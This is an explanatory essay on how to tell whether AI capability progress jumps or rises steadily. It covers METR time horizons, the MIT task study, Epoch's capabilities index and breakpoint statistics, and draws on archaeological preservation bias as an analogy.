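*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the largest test of whether AI gets better at work in jumps. It compares two ways AI might take over tasks of different lengths. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always succeed at tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fail at longer ones, so a slightly better model can suddenly do a whole group of tasks that earlier models couldn't. In a "rising tide", the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and a better model does somewhat better at all of them.

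The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples, each with all the information needed to do the work. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

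People who had worked in the occupation for at least six months judged the answers, without being told that AI had written them. Each person rated five models' answers to the same example from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems. They ended up with 60,845 ratings.

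The models' answers were good enough to use without edits in 60% of cases. They were at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7%, and better in 27%. Task length made little difference. On a fitted curve, the models succeeded at about 63% of tasks that take a person one hour and 57% of those that take ten. For tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models of each period rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and it rose at a similar pace for shorter and longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI progress at work is mainly a "rising tide."

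METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found something more like a crashing wave in software and research tasks. Making a task ten times longer cuts the odds of success (successes per failure) by about two-thirds in METR's data and by about a quarter in the MIT data. At METR's rate, a model that succeeded at 63% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 37% of ten-hour tasks.

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. METR included tasks that take only a few seconds, but its curve stays steep without the shortest ones. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the MIT curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining many models might have blurred several steep curves into a flat one, but the curves for individual models were mostly just as flat.

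They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have a definite right answer, and longer ones may involve more steps that all have to go right, as in the ten-step calculation. Much office work is more forgiving, since a report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send.

Subject matter is a plausible reason, but it cannot be the only one, because the MIT curve for computing and mathematical occupations is nearly as flat as the curve for all occupations. How the researchers presented the tasks may have mattered more. Each example was about 150 words long, and models had to answer in no more than 700. They did not have to search files, run a program or ask a client follow-up questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they had to leave such work out. A job may take a person ten hours largely because of those steps.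 Without them, a ten-hour task could be only slightly harder for a model than a one-hour task.

Unreliable ratings would also flatten the curve, pushing the results towards a rising tide. If raters had tossed coins, for example, they would have passed half of the answers at every length. The real raters did much better than that, and Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise affected their estimates much.

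The MIT score is itself all-or-nothing, since a 7 counts as a success and a 6 as a failure in the main results. The curve was flat at that pass mark, and raising the mark to 8 or 9 kept it flat, so a pass mark doesn't have to produce a surge. A surge seems to depend on whether a single mistake ruins the whole result.

However, an average over thousands of tasks can rise smoothly even if performance on individual tasks jumps. Models might go from failing to succeeding at tax letters in one year and at lesson plans in the next, while the average rises steadily. The study is evidence against sudden changes that affect all tasks of a given length at once, but a person whose job consists mainly of one task could still face an abrupt and unwelcome change.

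The same data can also make progress sound either steady or explosive, depending on the measure. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, while the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Both figures are correct because the curve of success rate against task length is so flat that raising the success rate by about two points is enough to double the length. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate for this reason. They warn that on an almost flat curve, the doubling time could be extremely short even if AI could do hardly any more work than before.

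If the trend continued, success rates would reach 88% to 97% for most of these tasks by 2030. The researchers treat that as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest model they tested came out in August 2025, so they cannot tell from their data whether progress has sped up since.

Depending on the test, AI could do more than half of the work or less than 5% of it. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Freelance clients want a finished product, and producing one often takes a long chain of dependent steps, which a 700-word answer avoids.

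### Choosing a proxy

Anyone who wants to test for a jump should choose the measure, the scoring rule and the size of change that would count before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever measure happens to show a jump. If each of 20 unrelated benchmarks has a 5% chance of showing a false jump in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But choosing a measure in advance doesn't make it a good one. Garrod and Leakey had their European framework ready before they started digging, and it still misled them. The tester also needs a reason to think that the measure follows the thing it stands for.

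Several measures are better than one if they do not share the same weakness. Ten benchmarks that give credit only for perfect answers may all jump together merely because of that scoring, and combining them into an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would not remove the problem. When good measures disagree, as Paige's counts of steps and tool types did, the evidence supports only the claim that one of them changed and the other may not have.

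A graded measure is usually preferable, but it needs room for scores to rise. By 2025, the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of its questions have errors in the official answers. Even a huge leap in ability could hardly raise scores on such a test. Keeping the detailed scores also helps, because other people can then move the pass mark and see whether the jump moves with it or disappears.

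The right measure depends on the decision. A clinic manager who wants to send out AI-written letters unread should count the letters that are fit to send, because an average of nine correct sentences out of ten can still leave many letters with an error. A college planning courses for the next five years would do better to follow the graded score, since it may be too late to change the courses by the time the all-or-nothing score rises.

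## Allow for what the record leaves out

Even a good measure can give the wrong date if much of the evidence is missing. Preservation bias is the distortion that arises when only some of the evidence survives or is published. It can make a change look more sudden or more gradual than it was, so anyone who objects that a record is patchy also has to work out which way the gaps would skew the result.

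### How a slow change can look sudden

Rivers wash away some old deposits, later sediment buries others, and acid soils dissolve bone. Suppose people make the same number of ornaments every year, and half of the surviving ornaments disappear every 20,000 years. A quarter of the ornaments from 40,000 years ago would remain, but only a sixteenth of those from 80,000 years ago. The younger deposits would hold four times as many, even though people had made ornaments at the same rate in both periods.

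Decay of this kind looks like smooth growth, but it looks like a jump when archaeologists require a minimum number of finds. Suppose people made 1,600 ornaments per millennium, and archaeologists find one in fifty of the survivors. They will have about eight from the millennium around 40,000 years ago, two from around 80,000 years ago, and probably none from around 160,000 years ago. If they followed a rule like Klein's and required at least five before concluding that people habitually made ornaments, they would date the start of the habit to about 54,000 years ago.

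Stone survives almost anything, but wood, hide, feathers and plant fibre usually rot unless the ground is very dry, frozen or waterlogged. If people wore seeds and feathers for 50,000 years and then switched to shell, the oldest surviving ornaments would date from the switch. Short-lived habits are also easy to miss. Sterelny and Hiscock point out that the regional innovations archaeologists know about in Africa lasted long enough, and spread far enough, to be visible today.

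Researchers have nonetheless drawn large conclusions from what survives. According to *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, different researchers have taken the spread of sophisticated objects between about 70,000 and 50,000 years ago as a sign of fully fledged language, long-range planning, abstract thought or better working memory.

Archaeologists have also dug far more intensively in Europe than in Africa. If they had searched Europe ten times as thoroughly, a habit equally common on both continents would have left ten times as many known examples there. This can create a false jump in the worldwide record. When people who already made ornaments in Africa moved into Europe, the number of known ornaments would have risen sharply even if their habits hadn't changed, because archaeologists later searched Europe more thoroughly.

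Research is uneven within Africa as well. *Evidence for Earlier Stone Age ‘coastal use’* reports that archaeologists working on the coast of South Africa's Cape provinces have concentrated on the origins of modern behaviour. On Namibia's coastal plain, most research has been geological because of the diamond deposits, and many reported Stone Age sites remain unstudied. Birin (2025), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, also found that politics and research traditions had shaped what archaeologists know of the southern African Middle Stone Age. This may partly explain the prominence of Blombos Cave, which is in the Cape.

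### Correcting for decay

The most widely used correction for decay relies on volcanoes. Contreras and Codding, in *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*, explain how Todd Surovell and colleagues developed it. Eruptions leave deposits on land, which erode, and particles in polar ice, which escape that erosion. By comparing the number of dated volcanic deposits of each age with the ice record, the team estimated how much of the land record had disappeared. Their 2009 formula, which *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* gives in full, is approximately

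*n* = 5.73 million × (*t* + 2,176)⁻¹·³⁹

Here *t* is age in years, and *n* is the relative number of deposits expected from that age if deposits had formed at a constant rate. Archaeologists correct a count of finds by dividing it by *n*. Under the formula, deposits from 40,000 years ago should be about 41% as common as those from 20,000 years ago. So if there are 100 finds from the later date and 50 from the earlier one, the corrected ratio is about 100 to 120, and the apparent growth becomes a slight decline.

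In this formula, unlike in the ornament example, loss slows with age. Half of all fresh deposits disappear within about 1,400 years, but it takes roughly another 14,000 years for half of the deposits that are already 20,000 years old to disappear. Presumably those that last so long are mostly in sheltered places.

The formula describes a world average, and Surovell and colleagues offered it only as a first approximation. Contreras and Codding tested it on simulated data, where they knew the true population. In many cases, neither applying the formula nor leaving the data uncorrected was adequate. Corrections based on the ages of local landforms were more accurate.

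The correction also covers too short a period for much of the dispute about modern behaviour. A newer version uses more than 4,000 radiocarbon dates but goes back only 40,000 years, which leaves out most of the Middle Stone Age. If the two formulas are extended to 80,000 years anyway, they estimate that deposits of that age are about 2.3 to 2.5 times rarer than those from 40,000 years ago, rather than four times rarer as in the ornament example. A fourfold rise in finds could therefore be entirely due to decay or partly real, depending on which rate of loss is right.

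The assumed rate of loss can change the date of an apparent break, as *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* points out in a dispute about when North America's large mammals began to decline. One sensible precaution is to do the analysis both with and without the correction, as *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* does.

*Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago* (Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, 2024) tests whether decay explains the human revolution, the point about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago when symbolic objects become much more common in the record. If decay had hidden a long build-up, correcting for it should have revealed a gradual rise before then. The corrected record showed no such rise, and the peak remained.

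This is good evidence that decay alone did not create the peak. But Kelly and colleagues add that research bias may explain much of the peak, so the evidence does not re-establish Klein's revolution. A correction also only multiplies what archaeologists have found, so the corrected number is still zero where they have found nothing.

### How a sudden change can look slow

An incomplete record can also make a sudden event look gradual, a problem palaeontologists first described for extinctions. If a disaster kills thirty species in a single year, someone will probably find a fossil of a common species from shortly before the disaster, but the last known fossil of a rare one may be many thousands of years older. The species then appear to have died out one at a time. This is called the Signor–Lipps effect, after the two researchers who described it in 1982.

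The same thing happens in reverse with beginnings, because the oldest known example of something is almost always younger than the true first. Some palaeontologists call this the Sppil–Rongis effect, which is Signor–Lipps spelled backwards. The error tends to be largest for things that were rare.

This weakens one of the arguments for gradual change in Africa. Even if people had started making beads, bone points and engravings at the same time, the oldest known examples would have scattered dates, like those that McBrearty and Brooks took as evidence of a slow build-up. Klein's date would still be too recent, because any such burst would have to be older than the oldest find, and *Symbolic innovation at the onset of the Upper Paleolithic in Eurasia* reports shell beads from as early as 142,000 years ago.

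Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, estimated the size of the error with a simulation. In it, a hundred people arrive on a continent like North America 13,500 years ago. Their numbers grow by up to 1% a year until they approach 10,000, and they hunt one species to extinction in 514 years. Surovell then let the records of both the people and the species decay and drew 30 dated samples from each.

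In the median run, the oldest human site found dated from 486 years after people arrived, while the last animal found dated from only 58 years before the extinction. In more than half of the runs, the animals seemed to have died out before the people who killed them arrived. The first people are hard to detect because there are so few of them, whereas animal remains from shortly before the extinction are plentiful. Even with 500 dates, the estimate of human arrival was off by 179 years.

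Faster population growth reduced the error. At 3.5% a year and with 30 dates, the oldest site was only 223 years too young. Much the same is probably true of habits. A habit that catches on quickly will leave evidence from close to its start, but the long early phase of one that spreads slowly will be missing, so it will appear to begin late.

Errors in dating also turn steps into slopes. If everyone adopted a habit exactly 50,000 years ago, and the dates of finds had a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3,000 years, the finds would seem to build up like this:

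| Measured age (years) | Share of the full level |
|---|---|
| 56,000 | 2% |
| 53,000 | 16% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 47,000 | 84% |
| 44,000 | 98% |

An instant change now seems to have taken about 12,000 years. Finding more objects would not make it look sharper unless the dates also became more accurate. A few finds would even seem older than the true first one, so dating errors can partly cancel or outweigh the Signor–Lipps effect. Burrowing animals and trampling feet cause a similar problem by moving objects between layers, which leaves a few newer objects among older ones.

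### Gaps in the AI record

Outsiders usually see only the AI models that companies release, and releases come at irregular intervals. Suppose a company's best model starts with a score of 50 and improves by one point a month. The company releases models in months 0, 2, 4 and 12.

| Month of release | Score | Gain since last release | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | – |
| 2 | 52 | 2 | 1 |
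| 4 | 54 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 62 | 8 | 1 |

Someone who compares each model with the previous one will see two small improvements and then an eight-point jump. Plotting the scores by date makes the jump disappear. But the company would have published the same four scores if it had made no progress after month 4 and then gained eight points in month 12, so a gap in the record can hide a real jump as well as create a false one.

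Plotting by release date does not help if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it varies. Suppose the company held each of the first three models back for four months, then released the fourth immediately. The releases would come in months 4, 6, 8 and 12, and the last gain would be eight points in four months. Progress would seem to have doubled in speed, though only the delay had changed. Longer safety testing would make steady progress look like a slowdown.

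The Signor–Lipps effect has an equivalent in AI too. The first public demonstration of an ability usually comes after the first system that had it, because companies test models before release and users take time to discover what a model can do. If a model has five new abilities at release and people notice them over the following year, a list of first demonstrations will make a single step look like steady progress.

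Tests for AI also have a short useful life. Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out. They describe a model's score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If capability rises in four equal steps, scores might go from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems to speed up and then stall, although every step was the same size. When researchers replace the test with a harder one, the best model might score 2% again, and the same pattern would repeat.

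Ho and colleagues get round this by using models that have taken several tests to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the same approach. The scale is least certain for the newest benchmarks, where people look for signs that progress is speeding up, because few models have done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult these tests are.

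Combining tests into one scale also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If researchers wrote many more coding tests, Claude models could appear to pull ahead without having improved, much as digging mainly in Europe biases the record.

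Scores can also rise because test questions posted online end up in the text that developers use to train new models. A model that can answer half the questions on a 100-question test would normally score 50. If it had memorised the answers to 40 of them, it would get those right along with half of the other 60, scoring 70 with no gain in ability. On new questions of equal difficulty, it would score about 50.

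### Gaps that people choose

AI developers keep records, so much of the missing evidence still exists. Anyone judging a claimed jump in AI should therefore ask for the intermediate results before trying to estimate them.

The disadvantage is that companies choose what to withhold. Bone decays regardless of which theory it supports, but a company may have reasons to publicise record-breaking results and keep quiet about disappointing models, which would make progress look faster than it is. It may also keep its strongest model to itself, for safety or to protect a lead, which would make progress look slower. Archaeologists' choices distort their record too, as when they neglected Namibia's coast, but they were not hiding anything they had found there.

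So no formula like Surovell's can correct the AI record. His team could assume that loss depended mainly on age, and they had the ice for comparison. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the ice would be a complete, dated list of the models a company had trained, checked by an outside auditor. Even without scores, the list would show how many models were missing from the public record and when the company had trained them.

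### Checking a chart for missing evidence

The easiest precaution is to plot every known model, because a chart of record-setters leaves out informative results. Suppose four models in a row have true abilities of 54, 56, 58 and 60, but the second scores 59 by luck while the others score exactly their true abilities. The records are then 54, 59 and 60, which looks like a breakthrough followed by near-stagnation. Including the third model's 58 makes it easier to see that the 59 may have been a fluke.

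Ho and colleagues fitted their main trend only to models that were the best available at release. That is reasonable for measuring how fast the best models improve, but a reader looking for a jump should also see the other models. Small, cheap models need separate labels, since many such releases could lower the average even while the best models kept improving.

The equivalent for archaeologists is to include sites where they found no ornaments. If one site in 20 contains beads, there is an 86% chance of finding none at three sites, so finding none at three means very little. Finding none at 300 sites would be strong evidence that people there rarely or never made beads that could survive.

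A chart of AI progress should also mark the gaps in its record: long periods without releases, changes of benchmark, and tests on which the best models score near the maximum. Where companies disclose the date they finished a model, it is more useful than the release date.

The last check is to ask what the chart would look like if nothing unusual had happened in the gaps. The researchers in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* did something similar. They worked out what the record would look like if the population had stayed the same size and older material had simply decayed, then looked for departures from that. For AI, the simplest version is to draw a straight line across the gap and compare its slope with the earlier trend. (If the earlier trend was steady percentage growth, the line should be straight on a logarithmic scale.)

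In the example with four releases, the line from month 4 to month 12 rises by one point a month, as it did before, so we don't need to assume a jump. If the last model had scored 78 instead of 62, the line would rise by three points a month. Provided the scores were sound, progress must then have sped up at some point during the gap. The gain could have come in one large step or over eight faster months, and someone would have to test models from the gap to find out which.

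## Test whether the trend breaks

People see bends in almost any dozen scattered points, so checking for a real departure from the earlier trend takes a statistical test. The test fits at least two curves to the same data. One keeps a single rate throughout, and the other can change its slope or level at some date, called the breakpoint.

A curve that can bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because setting the bend to zero gives the straight line. A closer fit is therefore weak evidence that the trend bends. A fairer test is to hide the later results, fit both to the earlier ones, and see which predicts the hidden results better.

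### Two series to test

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI system then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

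*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the system has a 50% chance of success. If *β* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

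The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

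In METR's original series, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons (METR, 2026). The table gives METR's new estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
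|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The ranges widen because there are too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new assessment that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

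The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same kind of curve, with a model's capability *C* in place of log *h* and a benchmark's difficulty *D* in place of log *t*. METR bases difficulty on how long people take to complete a task, whereas the ECI estimates it from AI models' scores. Ho and colleagues built the scale behind the index from 1,324 scores from 179 models, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not build in any trend over time.

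The zero of this scale is arbitrary, since adding five to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. That makes it meaningless to call one model twice as capable as another. But a test for a break only needs to compare how fast capability rose in different years, and we can still say that it rose twice as fast in one year as in another. The benchmark weights are a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

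METR's scale depends on a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with a more flexible curve and found that the assumption fails for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

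The best models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, just when progress seemed to speed up, so some of the apparent break may come from the scale. But the scale can't explain all of it. From February to November 2025, when the best models were well past the easy stretch, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours, a doubling time of a little under four months.

### Four measures and eight curves

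The most thorough public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI, which maintains the ECI, fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

| Curve | What it means for progress |
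|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible step in level and a possible change in rate |
| A line with at most one bend | A possible change in rate, at a date the software chooses |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration whose strength depends on the fitted power |
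| Exponential | Growth that speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite on a particular date |

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The time horizon was already plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means it doubles at a steady rate, and an exponential curve means each doubling takes less time than the last.

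Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version contained only models that beat every earlier model when they came out, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between successive records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

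Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data and measuring how far its predictions missed the later results. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The researchers had chosen error over the following six months as their main measure before they made the comparison. They also reran it leaving out single observations or short blocks of data, to see whether a different curve would predict best.

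Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in all four versions of the data. Across those three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models, so the series contains both a step in level and a change in rate.

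The three results are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and the mathematics index shares some of its tests with the ECI. Epoch AI also made its comparison after reasoning models had already done well, so the best-performing curve partly describes results that were already known. Testing the curves by prediction reduces that problem but cannot remove it, because the idea of splitting the models this way came from the same period as the data. Still, a single straight line did worse even in a test that does not reward flexibility alone, which is good evidence that something changed in these three measures.

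WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on work under such tight limits. But the WeirdML series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break.

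### Success on work that is easy to check

The measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer automatically by running a program or comparing a number with the right one. This suits them to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Checking whether a research plan is worth pursuing is harder and may take years. A break in the trend for programming and mathematics is therefore weak evidence of a break for work like planning research.

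METR's November update included some work of the second kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades cannot show whether the pace of improvement changed.

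Results from ordinary work are also less impressive than benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

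Horizons on real work can be shorter and still grow just as fast. If they doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 20 months, and a chart on a logarithmic scale would show two parallel lines. Naam also has some evidence about the rate. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is the right comparison, but it covers only four months and deserves more weight as the series gets longer.

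### How long a break takes to detect

Even a real acceleration can't be confirmed at first, because a single good result may be luck. To estimate how long detection takes, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, so they knew when each acceleration began. They then generated imperfect benchmark scores for these models. A program estimated capability from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend, and reported an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

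With a moderate amount of random error and all models speeding up, the program detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Random error affected detection time most. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. When every model sped up, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Reducing the error, for example by giving the same models more tests, is therefore a good way to get earlier warning.

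These times also assume that the models are available to test. If a developer keeps its best models private for six months, outsiders have to wait six months longer.

The program detected accelerations quickly, but it also raised false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If 20 of 100 periods contained a real doubling, then even a program that caught all 20 would raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only two in five alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues sensibly treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

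On the real data, the program placed a bend in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. It did not flag this as an acceleration because the threshold was set at 2. This cut-off has the same defect as a trait list that requires eight traits out of ten. A small difference near the line changes the verdict, so the ratio is more informative than the verdict.

Oddly, the bend comes five months before o1-preview. This may be because a fitted line that can bend but not jump tends to bend too early when the data contain a step. Suppose a score rises by one point a month until a new kind of model adds three points at once, and then rises by two points a month. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier one three months before the new model existed. A fitted breakpoint is therefore a poor guide to when a change happened, and an even poorer guide to what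 caused it.

### A stack of S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) reads METR's series differently. New technologies often improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. The paper argues that AI progress might be several such curves on top of one another, and that it would flatten unless a new breakthrough started another.

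In their main model, the time horizon is the product of the base model's ability, which comes from more data and larger size, and a second ability, which comes from training in reasoning. Suppose the base model's ability stalls after raising the horizon to 10 minutes. If reasoning multiplies that by 2, 4 and 8 in successive periods, the horizon goes to 20, 40 and 80 minutes, and looks as if it will keep doubling. But if the multiplier then goes to 9 and 10, the horizon rises to only 90 and 100 minutes.

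Ge and colleagues fitted this model to 15 record-setting AI models released up to November 2025. They estimated that base ability had passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential one until about July 2026 and levelled off after that. They also fitted a single S-curve to the whole series and found that its midpoint had already passed, in June 2025.

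The single curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured the errors. They used squared errors in minutes. A curve that is 20% out misses by 36 minutes for a model with a three-hour horizon, but by only 0.8 minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon. After squaring, the first miss counts about 2,000 times as much, so the last few models almost determine the fit. METR's line minimises errors on a logarithmic scale, where both misses count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they present their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

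METR objects more generally that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. At a twentieth of its final height, a standard S-curve is only 5% below the exponential it started on. Tiny differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Later results count heavily against the single curve. A symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, the longest horizon was about 2 hours in April 2025 and 3.6 hours in August, so a curve with its midpoint in June would level off between 4 and 7 hours. By February 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

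The two-part model is harder to judge, because its forecast began to differ from METR's only in July. Evidence published since then shows no sign of levelling off on easily checked tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. The flattening that Ge and colleagues thought plausible for the second half of 2026 has not appeared, though a few months is too short a period to rule out a later plateau.

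Their broader idea survives, but it may be too hard to disprove. If progress continues, a supporter can always say that another breakthrough must have started another curve. Testing the idea requires defining a breakthrough beforehand. *METR Time Horizons* makes a more specific prediction, which can be tested because it gives a cause and a date. It predicts that growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

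### How a test can go wrong

The simplest mistake is to choose the breakpoint after looking at the chart. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days if the series starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. All three figures are correct, but someone who wants a dramatic headline can pick the last. A program that searches for the best breakpoint has the same problem, because it picks the date where the two slopes differ most, even if that difference is due to chance. One remedy is to run the same search on many simulated series that have no break and see how often it finds a break as large as the one in the real data.

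A short series makes the trend hard to estimate even when nobody picks the date. METR's January estimates included only 11 record-setting models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Five months and a few models later, METR's figure for the whole period since the start of 2024 was 109 days on its old tasks and 89 on its new ones. Each point can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

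Errors that affect every point equally do less harm. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the series to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. On a logarithmic scale, such an error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether they did without more data.

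The last point in a series has more influence on the slope than one in the middle. Suppose five models come out at equal intervals, and the horizon doubles each time. If the estimate for the last model is twice what it should be, the fitted line is 20% too steep. The same error in the third model's estimate would not change the slope. The newest model is also the one METR can measure least precisely.

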